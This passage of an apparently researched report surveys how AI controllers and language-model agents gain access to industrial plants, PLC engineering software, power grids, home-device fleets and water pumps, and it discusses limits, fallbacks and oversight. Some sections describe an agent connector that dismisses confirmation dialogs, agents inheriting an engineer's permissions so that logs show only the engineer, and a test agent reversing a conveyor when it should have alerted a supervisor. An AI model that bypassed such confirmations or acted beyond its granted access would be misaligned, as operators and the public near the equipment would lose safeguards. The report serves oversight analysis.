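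Yokogawa took the software through the lower levels of authority first. The software learned on a simulator built from the plant's design information, and engineers compared its choices with past operating data. Then it ran on live data while operators judged its suggestions and typed them into the control system themselves. It was given control of the valves only after this stage. The plant kept its emergency shut-off and fire protection systems and its interlocks, which block an action unless certain conditions are met. The companies also planned what staff would do if the AI malfunctioned.

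In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, an undated account of the project, plant personnel say they had "no worries at all" because they could stop the AI and go back to normal operation. But one of them also recalls that operators phoned several times during the 35 days to ask whether they could switch it off, because it was moving the valves in ways they hadn't thought of. The operators later grew comfortable with it.

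The test resumed after a maintenance shutdown and ran for most of a year. In March 2023 ENEOS Materials, which had taken over the JSR business, formally adopted the system. Yokogawa (2023) reports that the system used 40% less steam than manual control, ran stably while outdoor temperatures varied by about 40°C, and had no problems. The steam figure compares the AI with earlier manual operation, not on alternating days as in the Trane trials, and both companies had an interest in the system's success. The 2023 announcement also cites the AI model's continued use after the maintenance shutdown as evidence of robustness, but the later account says a new, more stable version started in April 2022, which makes the robustness claim doubtful. The claim that the software has controlled the valves for years is much better supported, because the customer's own staff describe it as routine.

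This system has spread further than the others. Yokogawa (2025) announced in October 2025 that several coordinated controllers were working at the oil company Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. They control the removal of acid gas and have cut the steam and chemical used in that process by 10 to 15%, according to Cook's *Yokogawa Electric Deploys AI Solution at Aramco’s Fadhili Gas Plant* (2025). Yokogawa calls them "AI agents", but they are learned controllers in the sense used here. On 19 November 2026, Yokogawa began selling a new version of its plant control system that supports AI control and includes AI functions as standard, according to its announcement, *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026). Each plant presumably still has to train and test a model for its own process, as Yokkaichi did, but it no longer needs a special project to connect one.

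### Batteries on the grid

Large batteries needed automatic control from the start, since part of their value is reacting faster than a person can. The Hornsdale Power Reserve, a 100 MW battery that Tesla built in South Australia for the energy company Neoen, opened in December 2017. Two weeks later, a large coal-fired unit in a neighbouring state tripped, and the battery began supporting the grid within a fraction of a second. It followed a fixed rule based on the grid's frequency, much as the pump in the tank example responds to the water level, and used no machine learning.

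The learned part works more slowly. Tesla's Autobidder software uses machine learning to forecast prices, and conventional optimisation to decide when to offer the battery's power and at what price. Australia's market operator combines all suppliers' offers and sends each supplier a target every five minutes. An accepted bid makes the battery charge or discharge, usually without human approval. This is an indirect form of "write alone within fixed limits", where the market's rules and the battery's own protection set the limits. Public information about the learned part comes mainly from Tesla, so this case is weaker evidence than the building trials. Hornsdale grew to 150 MW in 2020, and similar software now coordinates fleets of home batteries.

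### Why operators accepted it

Operators accepted these systems without having to understand them. Google's operators were surprised when the AI used winter weather to produce colder water than usual, and the staff at Yokkaichi say they learned new techniques by watching the valves. If a controller is useful because it does things that experts wouldn't, they can't vet it by asking whether they would have done the same, so they have to rely on limits to what it can do.

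The first limit was a narrow range of action. Google kept its system to a smaller operating range than the equipment allowed and accepted lower savings. At one of Trane's sites, the chiller setpoints could only go from 40 to 52°F, and a hand-written rule, not the neural networks, determined how many chillers ran. A mistake inside such a range usually wastes energy or makes a building uncomfortable. But owners can calculate the savings they lose by keeping the range narrow, so they always have a reason to widen it.

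These systems also had hard limits outside the model. Google's local control system, Trane's building controls and the interlocks at Yokkaichi all worked independently of the AI. Trane's controls could modify an instruction before passing it to the equipment. With these limits in place, the owners did not have to prove that the neural network would behave well in every situation, which nobody knew how to do.

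The third was a quick return to ordinary control. In the building trials, the old rules ran the plant by default, and the AI took over only when an operator flipped a switch. Control returned to the rules automatically if the AI broke a limit by more than a tolerated amount or failed to produce an instruction. After a manual shutdown, a person at Trane had to switch the AI back on. Making decisions at five-minute intervals also helped, because a large volume of cold water warms slowly enough for someone to notice.

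This last protection was weaker at Yokkaichi than at Google or in the Trane buildings, where ordinary control meant software that could run the equipment indefinitely. At Yokkaichi, experienced operators had controlled the two valves by hand because conventional automation had failed there. The production chief at ENEOS Materials cited the retirement of such operators as one of the pressures behind the project. The plant can switch the AI off today, but unless it keeps training operators, in ten years it may have fewer who know how to control the valves by hand.

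### What a controller's access implies for agents

By 2018 a neural network in the cloud was adjusting the cooling of working data centres, and by 2022 another was moving valves in a chemical plant, both with the facility owners' permission. These cases refute the claim that AI has no connection to physical controls, and they came years before the security agencies described models running inside PLCs.

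These cases don't show that general-purpose agents have the same access. The software in the Trane trials could output at most a dozen settings, so the worst it could do was choose bad values for them. An owner who trusts such a system with a chiller might not trust a language model with an engineer's password. The safety record from these tests also doesn't apply to general-purpose agents, because each test covered a single process and used software that wasn't trying to get around its limits.

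A different program might be able to use the same connection, though. Before the trials, Trane had to modify its building controls to accept instructions from an outside program. Once the controls can do this, connecting another program is a much smaller job. Limits in the local controls would still apply to the new program, but the 59 rules about settings were part of the learned controller's own software and would be removed with it.

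## Language models reach engineering and operator software, 2023 to 2026

Engineers connected learned controllers to equipment one process at a time, building the connections separately for each plant. Language models were instead added to the software that engineers in every industry use to program controllers. The large automation suppliers began adding assistants to this software around 2023, and by 2026 a standard way of connecting AI to other programs had spread to SCADA as well.

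An engineer who wants to change the pump's program at the town's tank usually edits a copy on a computer. The copy is part of a project that also contains the operators' screens and a description of the hardware. The engineer then compiles the edited program into a form the PLC can run, tests it and loads it into the PLC. The pump follows the old program until the new one is loaded. An assistant that can only edit the project therefore has much less power than one that can also load the result, provided somebody checks the project before the program is loaded.

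### Assistants that write control logic

In April 2026 Siemens released the Eigen Engineering Agent, which works directly in projects in TIA Portal, the company's engineering software. It writes PLC code, builds operators' screens and configures devices. According to Siemens (2026), the agent breaks a task into steps, carries them out, checks the result against the project's requirements and tries again until the work is ready for an engineer to review. In June Siemens announced that the agent could also read electrical design files and add the devices and connections in them to the project.

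Engineers still review the code the agent generates. Siemens' diagram of how customers use the agent shows the user reviewing the code and then importing it into the project. Antomatix's *Siemens Eigen Engineering Agent*, an overview from a site that teaches PLC programming, repeats Siemens' warning that it can't guarantee correct code and that engineers must check it. Siemens' product page, *Eigen Engineering Agent*, lists code, tests, screens, drives and network configuration among the agent's capabilities, but not loading a program into a running controller, so by this description a person transfers the agent's project changes to the plant.

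The review matters because control logic can be valid code and still be wrong. Antomatix built a test project in which a motor runs when "start" and "stop" are both on, instead of when "start" is on and "stop" is off. The faulty line differs from the correct one by one word and would still compile. Only a test based on what the motor should do would expose the mistake. Siemens' agent also writes tests, which helps, but a wrong assumption about the machine can end up in both the code and the test.

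Siemens' figures make it hard to tell how widely engineers use the agent. In April the company said it had piloted the agent with over 100 companies in 19 countries, and in June it said that more than 100 companies in 19 countries were using it. The claimed improvement in quality also changed, from "up to 80 percent" in April to 80 percent in June. Siemens does not explain how it measured quality or say how much of the resulting code reached working plants.

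Beckhoff, a German maker of industrial computers, has a clearer rule for its assistant. Engineers review and approve every AI-generated result before the software applies it, according to Beckhoff's *Open, model-independent AI assistance for automation programming and controls engineering*. A second assistant, for machines that are already running, detects deviations, works towards a diagnosis with service staff and proposes actions with step-by-step instructions, according to Beckhoff's *TwinCAT 3 CoAgent for Operations*. This puts it at "recommend" on the five-level scale.

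Schneider Electric is less specific about human approval. Its assistant at first mainly supported engineering and code generation, according to Automation World's *Inside Schneider Electric’s New Industrial Copilot with Aurelien LeSant*. By April 2026, Schneider Electric (2026) was describing a group of agents that make routine design decisions and validate control logic before deployment, without specifying whether a person must approve it. The company also credits its platform with more than 6,000 hours of autonomous operation at an Indian hydrogen plant, but doesn't link this to a language model.

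Rockwell Automation (2026) emphasizes simulation more. For a trade fair that same month, it announced a virtual demonstration in which engineers and agents go from a factory model to a tested controller project before any hardware is in place. The test runs on a digital twin, a simulation of the equipment. It can catch many mistakes at little expense, but only those that involve something the simulation includes.

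Companies buy these tools mainly to get more done with scarce engineers, which could also weaken review. Siemens presents its agent as an answer to a shortage of skilled engineers, and Schneider reports that changes to production lines that once took weeks now take hours. If the tools produce more code while the number of people able to judge it stays the same or falls, each change will probably get less attention.

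Language models are also moving closer to the equipment. The nine security agencies wrote in December 2025 that large language models typically run on business networks. A month earlier, ManufacturingTomorrow's *Rockwell Automation to Advance Industrial Intelligence Through Edge-Based Generative AI* (2025) had described a small language model that Rockwell was adapting, with the chip company NVIDIA, to run on operators' panels (Purdue level 2) and at air-gapped sites, which have no connection to outside networks. Rockwell was still developing the product, and an assistant on a panel needn't have any control over the process. But once such models are available, disconnecting a plant from the internet will no longer be enough to keep language models out.

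### Connectors between agents and control software

An assistant that comes with one supplier's software can do only what that supplier has built in. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic introduced in late 2024, removes much of this restriction by giving AI systems a common way to use other programs.

A small program called an MCP server connects the AI application to the software and publishes a list of tools, each with a description. At the tank, one tool might read the depth and another might change the stop depth. The AI application passes the list to its language model, which picks a tool and fills in the values. The server then runs the tool and returns the result. The model can't use a tool through this route unless the server offers it, so the agent's level of authority depends on the list and on the permissions of the account the server uses.

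Several suppliers now offer such a connector, and independent programmers have written others. Inductive Automation introduced an official one for Ignition, its SCADA platform, in February 2026 (*MCP Module Early Access*). *ignition-mcp* and nodeblue-ai's *ignition-mcp-server* are independent alternatives. *WinCC OA MCP Server* documents a connector for a SCADA system that Siemens sells. CODESYS offers one for its PLC programming software, and Proxus offers one for its industrial data platform.

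| Connector | What an agent can change | Default or safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Ignition, official early version | Whatever the users' own scripts allow | It contains no tools until users write some |
| Ignition, independent versions | Live values and, in one of them, operators' screens | Read-only until someone enables writing |
| WinCC OA | Live values and configuration | The installer has to leave out the writing tools to prevent changes |
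| CODESYS | The engineering project | Each change appears in the open editor, where the engineer can check it |
| Proxus | Whatever its single writing tool allows | Its built-in assistant needs the user's approval for a change |

The independent Ignition connectors don't let an agent write unless someone decides to allow it, while WinCC OA lets it write unless someone decides to prevent it. The WinCC OA documentation lists setting a pump to 50% as a possible user request and includes a warning that changes directly affect the connected industrial process. Siemens includes the WinCC OA connector in a reference design that links factory SCADA to cloud language models from several companies. In CODESYS, unlike in Beckhoff's software, the engineer sees a change after the model has made it, although the change is still only in the project.

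The claim that AI isn't connected to the controls is out of date as a general rule, even for language models, because owners of control systems can now install products that make the connection. It is much less certain that many have done so at working plants. *ignition-mcp*, for example, had 184 downloads a week, and a download doesn't mean that anyone connected it to real equipment.

Progress on the official Ignition module has also been slower than its announcement suggested. Inductive Automation (2025) planned to release it in 2026, and the chief executive, Colby Clegg, said it would make building such connections "trivially easy". The company now plans to release the full version, with some ready-made tools, in February 2027. Users of the unsupported early version have reported long struggles to get it working. In a survey that users filled in to download it, about 80% said they wanted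 agents to help build projects, a larger share than named data analysis or troubleshooting. The company did not publish the number of respondents.

Other suppliers are at an earlier stage. The slides in AVEVA's *AI Security, Exploring DevOps use cases with an eye for security* (2026) present MCP connectors for its industrial software as future ideas. Some connectors don't involve control, such as one from Siemens that lets agents search product information, so counting connectors would be a poor way to measure write access.

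Independent programmers can also give an agent more authority than the supplier's own assistant has, because an approval step in that assistant doesn't apply to other agents using the same engineering software. Beckhoff promises that engineers approve every result from its assistant, but *te1000-mcp*, apparently an independent project, lets an agent configure, build and deploy projects in Beckhoff's engineering software. It can also handle dialog boxes that would otherwise hold up the work, though some dialog boxes exist to make a person confirm an action. T-IA Connect sells a similar tool for Siemens' TIA Portal from €10 a day.

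### Tests of agents that operate equipment

Researchers have given language models more direct authority than most suppliers offer, though mainly in laboratories and simulations. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (Xia, University of Stuttgart, 2026) brings together tests on a laboratory production line. In the first, published in 2023, agents turned 50 tasks written in ordinary language into sequences of machine operations, and 88% of the sequences ran successfully and did what the user had asked.

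In a second experiment, agents followed events on the line and chose the next command in 100 test cases. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, chose correctly in every routine case but in only 41% of cases involving something unexpected, such as a missing part or a failed sensor. In one case, a conveyor failed to move forward and the correct response was to alert a supervisor. The agent instead reversed the conveyor in case it was jammed, which is reasonable if there is a jam but dangerous if someone is reaching into the machine.

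Further training on examples from the line raised GPT-4o's score to 100%, including on the unexpected cases. On those cases, a much smaller model rose from 3% to 91%, while another fell from 19% to 9%. Xia cautions that such training is desirable only when engineers can characterize the situations that will arise. In a real plant, some of the most dangerous situations are ones nobody anticipated. The perfect score shows that the model learned the kinds of exception in the data, but not that it can handle new ones.

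*Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2025) tests a design with more checks. The automation company ABB funded the work, which was done at Imperial College London. One agent proposes an action, a simulation predicts the outcome, and a second agent compares the outcome with the limits. If the action would break a limit, a third agent rewrites the request and the first agent tries again. After a fixed number of failures, control passes to a conservative backup program or a person.

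In the first test, the models had to plan a route from a fault back to normal operation on abstract, randomly generated maps of up to 25 states. GPT-4o found a valid route every time within five corrections, but a small open model, Llama 3.2, succeeded on only 30% of the largest maps. Llama often repeated routes it had been instructed to avoid. The shortest routes were usually two or three steps long, and a textbook search algorithm would find them without error. The test shows whether a language model can follow a plant's rules, but it gives no reason to prefer one to a search algorithm for this job.

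In the second test, the models had to hold the average temperature of two small electric heaters at a setpoint while a fan blew on one of them. Vyas and Mercangöz compared the models with a PID controller, a standard formula that corrects a process according to the current error, the error accumulated over time and how fast the error is changing. On the real heaters, the average error with GPT-3.5 was 35% larger than with PID. The model took 34 seconds on average to decide, and sometimes more than a minute. The temperatures kept changing during that time, so its proposals were out of date and needed more corrections.

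Vyas and Mercangöz therefore ran most of the comparison in a simulation that paused while the models worked. Even there, the best language model's average error was about three times that of PID. The paper's summary calls the performance similar, which overstates how well the model did. The models also made basic physics mistakes. In one case a model gave both heaters equal power although one was already hotter, and in another it ignored heat loss. One model's temperature prediction was more than 3°C above the correct value after 30 seconds.

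Both works favour a gradual transfer of authority. Vyas and Mercangöz suggest starting with advice on non-critical matters. For use in real plants, they require predictable fallbacks, formal checks on the format of outputs and ways to isolate faults. Xia argues that people should remain able to review and override the agents, and that ordinary PLC programs are still more efficient and reliable for simple, repetitive tasks. Neither work sets a success rate at which an agent should be allowed to act alone. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026), a review of the wider field, describes language models as extending what control engineers can do, not replacing the engineers.

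The models in these experiments came out between 2022 and 2024, and current ones would almost certainly plan and calculate better, so the success rates are a poor guide to what agents can do in December 2026. The delays may be harder to remove, since newer models often spend longer on difficult problems. Such delays matter little for planning a day's production, but they rule out these models for the fastest control loops.

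### Agents with an engineer's permissions

Many of the safeguards in suppliers' own assistants do not apply if an engineer starts a separate, general-purpose agent on the computer that holds the plant's engineering software. A program normally runs with the permissions of the person who starts it, so the agent may be able to open the engineer's project files, use the same remote connection to the plant and act in sessions where the engineer is already logged in. If the engineer can load a new program into the tank's PLC, the agent may be able to as well. The waterworks would then have given an AI system the highest level of authority without anyone deciding to, and its records might show only the engineer's name.

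Users described the first steps towards this in a discussion on Inductive Automation's forum. About three-quarters of the early users were control or automation engineers, and a similar share used Claude Desktop, Anthropic's app for personal computers. To get a connection working, at least two switched off a requirement for encryption, and one tried removing the access restrictions altogether. Most of the connections they described ran within a single computer, where weaker security is less risky. One user who had built a simulator with an agent's help advised against using the tools in production. Nobody reported that an agent had disturbed a running plant.

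The evidence that engineers do this in working plants is weaker. Krans and Idzikowski's account of staff trying out AI tools on their own is plausible, because an engineer can install an agent without asking anyone. But it doesn't show how common this is, or how often these agents can reach a live controller.

An owner can limit the access an agent inherits by giving it its own identity. The official Ignition module requires a key for each agent, and the owner can give that key fewer permissions than the engineer has. Proxus's assistant instead uses the permissions of whoever is asking and makes a change only after that person approves it. Those permissions restrict the assistant tightly when the user can only view reports, but hardly at all when the user is a control engineer, and approval then becomes the main safeguard. A separate key covers only the connector, so an agent that can also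 operate other programs on the engineer's computer may still be able to reach the plant through the engineering software.

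## AI in power grids and water systems, 2025 and 2026

Power and water companies can buy the same engineering assistants and connectors as factories, but an error in their controls can affect far more people. Since the start of 2025, grid operators, which balance supply and demand across a region, and utilities, which serve customers from local networks, have announced many AI projects. Most of those with a named owner produce forecasts, checks or advice. Grid equipment has switched itself for decades, but by fixed rules rather than learning. AI's authority therefore depends on whether it is used for planning, forecasting, control-room work, or switching and dispatch.

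### Planning and connection studies

A new power station or data centre can't connect to the grid until engineers have studied how it would affect the lines around it. Some grid operators now use AI to process connection applications faster. *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO* (Khan, 2026) describes HyperQ, a tool that PJM, the largest US grid operator, deployed with Google's Tapestry project. Khan is PJM's chief strategy officer. HyperQ reads application documents, checks details such as whether a developer has proved its right to use a site, and flags possible deficiencies for staff.

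Other companies are trying similar tools. Canary Media's *These AI tools could help get clean power onto the grid faster* reports that PJM and the utility Duke Energy have both sped up parts of the process. In Texas, ERCOT is working with MIT on machine learning for connection planning, according to Walton's *Machine Learning Curves* (2026).

HyperQ belongs at "recommend" on the five-level scale, and its mistakes are among the least urgent in this section because the equipment involved often hasn't been built yet. Planning can still affect control, because engineers use studies to work out how much power a line or group of lines can safely carry, and control-room software later relies on such limits. If an AI tool produced those limits and nobody checked them closely, it would in effect be setting the bounds within which other software operates.

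### Forecasting and maintenance

Machine learning has been used longer in forecasting than in any other part of grid operation, and the newer projects mostly extend that use. Santee Cooper, South Carolina's state-owned power and water utility, announced in September 2026 that it would use Google's WeatherNext 2 model to improve its forecasts of electricity demand. *AI in the Power Sector*, a collection of articles from the trade publication Utility Dive, reports the utility's estimates that a one-degree error in the temperature forecast can change demand by about 100 MW and that buying emergency power to cover the gap can cost up to $100,000 an hour.

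A forecast can affect grid equipment without having access to any breaker. In the large US power markets, dispatch software calculates the cheapest safe output for each power station about every five minutes and sends these out as targets. The software uses ordinary optimisation, but one of its inputs is a demand forecast. If a learned model predicts too little demand, the software will schedule too little generation, even though no operator has accepted any advice. This is the indirect path described in the first section, operating across a whole region.

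Grids are well protected against moderate forecast errors. Operators keep power stations in reserve and can compare several forecasts, and automatic controls correct small imbalances within seconds. An error would be harder to spot by comparison if the forecasts shared it, for instance because they all depended on the same weather model.

AI maintenance tools affect the grid less directly than tools that control equipment, because a person decides whether to send a crew. The New York Power Authority has used AI to find overgrown vegetation in drone images, and Consolidated Edison, which supplies New York City, uses it to look for equipment problems before they affect customers. The main danger is that the software misses a fault and the crew goes elsewhere, which can also happen when people rank the jobs.

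Santee Cooper's chief financial officer, Tami Wilson, said the utility would also use agents to "execute multi-step processes autonomously" while people kept responsibility for accountability and risk management. The utility's examples concern financial planning, and it declined to say which processes it would automate. It may not intend to connect agents to its power stations or waterworks, but outsiders can't confirm that.

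### Advice in the control room

The most detailed account of AI agents at a grid operator concerns the California ISO, which manages the grid for about 80% of the state and part of Nevada and monitors reliability across much of the western United States. Every day it receives requests to take power stations and lines out of service, usually for maintenance. Staff have to check each request because two outages that are harmless separately can leave the grid short of power or overload a line if they happen together.

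In 2025 California ISO, the grid operator, began testing software called Genie, from the supplier OATI. Its *2025 Year in Review* confirms that the pilot used large language models to help coordinate planned maintenance. Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot* describes the preparation, which included meetings with more than 200 staff and tests on made-up cases. One agent picks out important terms in a request and flags discrepancies. Another searches past outages for similar ones, and a third compiles a nightly report. Operators tested the agents one at a time so they could trace an error to the agent that made it.

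Khuhro reports in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* that several of these agents were in daily use by 2026. Khuhro is a senior executive at OATI, so this is the supplier's account. Each night, the software checks more than 500 requests for the next day in under eight minutes. Another agent continuously monitors critical outages and raises an alert if conditions change. The reviewers see the evidence behind each recommendation and make the final decision. Khuhro doesn't describe any agent that can open a breaker or change a power station's output, so the system is at the "recommend" level.

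The eight minutes are the software's running time, not the staff time it saves. Before the pilot, reviewing a day's outages took roughly 40 hours of staff time. At the start, the California ISO planned to judge the software by whether it reduced that total. Khuhro reports that looking up a procedure now takes seconds instead of minutes, but gives no new figure for total review time.

The operator receives more than 500 new requests a day for power stations and 200 for transmission. If the 40 hours cover all of them, each request gets less than three and a half minutes of human review on average. Staff presumably pass simple requests quickly and spend longer on difficult ones. Once software marks which requests look difficult, a dangerous one that it fails to mark may get very little attention. When someone at a conference panel on the project asked how to test for events that a model misses,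 the panel recommended comparing the model with established methods and keeping people involved as a second line of defence. This is sensible, but people are a weaker second line if they use the model to decide which requests to check closely.

When the California pilot began, OATI said it was, to its knowledge, the first use of AI in real grid operations, according to Government Technology. That is true only in a narrow sense, because machine-learned forecasts were already in use and Tesla's bidding software had for years helped decide when the Hornsdale battery charged. The pilot differs in that language-model agents take part in a daily decision about which equipment will be available.

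Research projects involve AI more deeply in the operator's job. NLR's *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025) presents eGridGPT, an assistant that a US national laboratory is designing for control-room staff. It combines a language model with grid simulations and makes recommendations. One intended use is sorting alarms, which can arrive at 1,000 an hour. An operator can't read that many, so they have to be filtered automatically, and the filter affects what the operator believes is happening.

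Another government laboratory, PNNL, has described agents that would call conventional grid simulators through MCP, the connection standard discussed in the previous section. An agent would look for overloaded lines, consider a remedy, and then rerun the standard test of whether the grid could survive the failure of any one major component. The simulator calculates the physics independently of the language model, so it can catch the model's confident mistakes, but not errors caused by old or wrong data, because both would use the same data. PNNL researcher Alex Anderson warned that stale data could lead to invalid answers and potentially to cascading failures.

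Larger programmes have published less detail. MISO, which runs the grid for 42 million people in 15 US states and the Canadian province of Manitoba, announced a joint data platform with Microsoft on 6 January 2026. In a statement quoted by the American Public Power Association, MISO promised better prediction and faster decisions. A Reuters story carried by WKZO says the technology will help with "responding to" weather-related disruptions, which could mean anything from advice to automatic commands. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) reports that the US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission, a national programme for AI in science and technology, also funds tools to manage grid operations and support operators in real time. Funding these tools does not in itself give them authority to manage operations.

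European operators are also experimenting with tools that advise engineers. TenneT, which runs the Dutch high-voltage grid, has developed GridOptions, which looks for ways to relieve overloaded lines by rearranging connections at substations. Engineers choose from several options it offers for the following day. *Electric utilities can use AI to improve service*, from Stanford's Bits & Watts Initiative, describes a private meeting of about 70 executives and engineers from both sides of the Atlantic that Italy's grid operator, Terna, helped to lead. The resulting report doesn't attribute comments to people or organisations, so it is better evidence of what the industry is discussing than of what any one operator has installed.

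China's two main grid companies have built large AI models. China Southern Power Grid introduced one called MegaWatt in 2023, and State Grid, which supplies more than a billion people, announced its Guangming model in December 2024. The companies present them as general tools for the power industry, with uses ranging from inspecting equipment to supporting dispatchers, which might mean retrieving a procedure or drafting a switching order. The announcements don't make clear whether a language model sends commands to the Chinese grid.

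### Automatic switching and dispatch

Khan writes of PJM's plans, "We're not talking about autonomous operation of the grid." This matches the uses of AI that PJM has described, but much of the grid already operates without anyone approving each action. Protective relays disconnect a faulty line in a fraction of a second. Automatic generation control adjusts power stations every few seconds to balance supply and demand. People set the rules and handle unusual situations, but they would be far too slow to do this work.

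A common form of automation on local power networks finds a fault, isolates the damaged section and reconnects everyone else by another route. The public utility in Chattanooga, Tennessee, installed about 1,200 automatic switches in the early 2010s, which were later estimated to have cut the time its customers spend without power by around 40%. In China, State Grid's local companies have been changing such systems so that the software switches alone, without a dispatcher's confirmation. This moves the systems from "write after human approval" to "write alone within fixed limits". The decisions generally come from rules and a map of the network, not from a trained model.

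France's grid operator, RTE, has automatic controllers that each manage a small zone of the high-voltage grid. When a line is close to overloading, they can reduce the output of nearby wind farms or change how the lines are connected. They use ordinary optimisation, planning a short way ahead with a mathematical model of the zone. RTE has also run public competitions in which programmers trained AI systems to operate a simulated grid. Some entries kept the simulation running for weeks, often by combining a trained model with hand-written rules.

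Since December 2023, engineers at Britain's national system operator have been able to send instructions to many batteries at once through a new dispatch platform. An optimiser proposes the instructions, and one person can approve the whole group. This is much faster than calling or messaging each site, and it makes small batteries practical to use. But one approval can cover more instructions than anyone could check individually, so the engineer is in effect approving the optimiser's method.

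Operators have been slower to put learned controllers in charge here than in data-centre cooling. One reason is that an overloaded line can start a chain of failures in seconds, which leaves staff no time to take over. Another is that existing methods work well. Optimisation software already finds close to the cheapest dispatch, so a learned replacement would bring smaller gains than at Google or Yokkaichi and need stronger evidence that it works. The incentive is stronger where the calculations take too long, as with rearranging substations, and TenneT and RTE have concentrated their experiments there.

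Regulators may be part of the explanation. E&E News' *AI could make power grid more efficient — if utilities can persuade regulators* reports that advocates of the technology, including people who connect utilities with technology suppliers, complain that years of rejections have discouraged utilities from pursuing it. Regulators who must approve the cost of a new tool may reasonably want better evidence than a supplier's estimate, but their caution slows harmless uses along with risky ones.

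### Home batteries, car chargers and thermostats

Companies that control equipment in people's homes have much less reason to wait. A single battery or thermostat has almost no effect on the grid, but one platform may coordinate hundreds of thousands of them. The industry calls such a fleet a virtual power plant. The commands usually travel like this:

1. A grid operator or utility asks for help at a certain time, or a market price rises.
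2. The platform's software, in the cloud, decides which devices should respond and by how much.
3. It sends commands over the internet, often through the cloud service of the company that made the device.
4. The device checks the command against its own limits and carries it out. A battery might refuse to discharge below a certain level, for instance.

Nobody at the utility or in the home approves each command. The owner agreed to this when joining and can usually override it. The platform therefore has "write alone within fixed limits" access to every device in the fleet. The AI in the control rooms described above has far less authority, but over much larger equipment.

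The capacities that companies report are not all the same kind of figure.

| Fleet | Reported size | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| Home batteries in California, mainly from Sunrun and Tesla | 535 MW | Average output of more than 100,000 batteries over two hours in a test on 29 July 2025 |
| Renew Home (United States), mostly thermostats | About 3 GW in 2024 | The company's estimate of the demand it can shift or reduce |
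| Kraken, from Britain's Octopus Energy, including many car chargers | Roughly 2 GW in 2025 | The company's figure for the devices it manages |

The California figure is the most reliable because the batteries delivered that power, roughly half the output of a large nuclear reactor. The other two figures vary because a thermostat can reduce demand only if the air conditioning or heating is running, and a charger only if a car is plugged in and charging. Renew Home's 50 GW is a target for 2030. Even so, few power companies can change this much demand or supply from a single piece of software.

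According to public descriptions, these systems combine trained models with ordinary optimisation. The models predict when a driver will need the car, how quickly a house will warm up or what electricity will cost. An optimiser then usually draws up the schedule, much as Tesla's software does for large batteries. Companies rarely publish enough detail for an outsider to tell how much the final decision depends on the trained models. The distinction between model and optimiser matters less here than it would in a chemical plant, because a bad price forecast and a bad schedule would both reach every device at the same time.

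Some of the software that utilities use with these devices only analyses their data. Utility Dive reports that the company Bidgely studied car charging among 10,000 Ameren Missouri customers and identified 73 whose charging, if better managed, could spare the utility expensive upgrades. Bidgely did a similar study of 100,000 NV Energy customers in 2023. The software read data to help with planning and didn't control anyone's charger. A press release that counts "devices on our platform" can include both devices that the software only monitors and devices that it controls.

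A 2022 case from Colorado, which did not involve AI, shows what happens when customers can't override a utility's control of their devices. On 30 August, during a heatwave, Xcel Energy reduced air conditioning through its customers' thermostats, and about 22,000 households couldn't change the temperature back for several hours. They had joined a voluntary programme that normally let them override such changes, but the utility had declared an emergency, which gave it final control over the thermostats.

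Limits inside the device offer better protection because they don't rely on the platform. If every charger in a country started the minute cheap electricity began, demand would jump. Great Britain therefore requires new home chargers to wait for a random period, by default up to ten minutes, before they respond to a price change like this, though the owner can cancel the delay. The delay softens a sudden jump, but, like the float switch at the tank, it guards against only one problem and can't correct a schedule that is wrong for the whole evening.

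### New York asks its utilities for a list

No public register records which AI systems a utility uses or what they can control. On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission ordered electric, gas and water utilities to file, within 60 days, their AI policies and a complete inventory of how they use AI. The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026) adds that utilities will report twice a year and must state whether each system uses classical machine learning or generative AI. It describes the requirement as one of the first of its kind in the United States.

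The commission was reacting to what it called a "growing dependency". In its order, it listed hallucinations, wrong configurations, cyberattacks and brittleness among the risks, and warned of consequences for safety and reliability. Dennis DiBari of the state's Department of Public Service described AI in critical infrastructure as a threat that hadn't existed a few years earlier. National Grid, one of the utilities, said it would provide the inventory and pointed to its existing policies on customer data and regulation.

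The order defines AI broadly, as any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments to meet goals people have set. That should include learned pump controllers as well as chatbots, and perhaps some conventional automation. But whether a system is generative or classical is a poor guide to its authority. A small conventional model may write setpoints all day while a generative assistant only searches manuals. An inventory entry such as "outage management" could describe a forecast, a recommendation or automatic switching. The inventory would be much more useful for judging access if each entry also listed what the system can change and who can stop it.

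A list of systems also doesn't show what they did. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, cites an expert who believed that few utilities could work out afterwards what information an AI system had used, what actions it had taken and why. This was one person's judgement, not a survey result. Wilden reports more generally that uneven or unauditable outputs are holding back wider use.

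The remark is believable because an ordinary log isn't enough to reconstruct a decision. If an operator approves a bad outage on an agent's advice, investigators need the data the agent had then, its model version, its recommendation and what the operator saw. The usual record may contain only the approval and the operator's name. A June 2026 report by the security firm Netwrix, covered in *AI in the Power Sector*, found that about three-quarters of organisations don't fully oversee what their AI tools' accounts are doing. Netwrix sells products for this problem, and its figures aren't specific to utilities, but they are consistent with the remark.

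The commission's authority over water is also limited. It regulates private water companies, but New York City and most other large places in the state have public systems. The inventory will therefore provide little information about the systems that supply most New Yorkers.

### Pumps, air and chemicals in water systems

Water systems suit machine-learning controllers better than power grids do in some ways. Tanks and pipes hold a reserve, most processes change over minutes or hours, and pumping uses enough electricity to make savings worthwhile. Machine-learning software began controlling some pumps before 2025. At the Winneke treatment plant, Melbourne Water trained models on past operating data to find the combination of pumps and speeds that would deliver a given flow with the least energy. The software could then start, stop and adjust the pumps itself. The utility put the saving at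 around 20%. Operators had previously chosen the pumps by hand, so they had a familiar fallback.

In north-west England, United Utilities tried software from Emagin on the network around Oldham. It predicted demand and scheduled the pumps to use cheaper electricity, and the companies reported savings of about 22% in energy costs. Moving pumping to the night can reduce the bill without reducing the amount of electricity used. Both results come from the utilities and their suppliers, and neither had a comparison as careful as the alternating days in the Trane trials.

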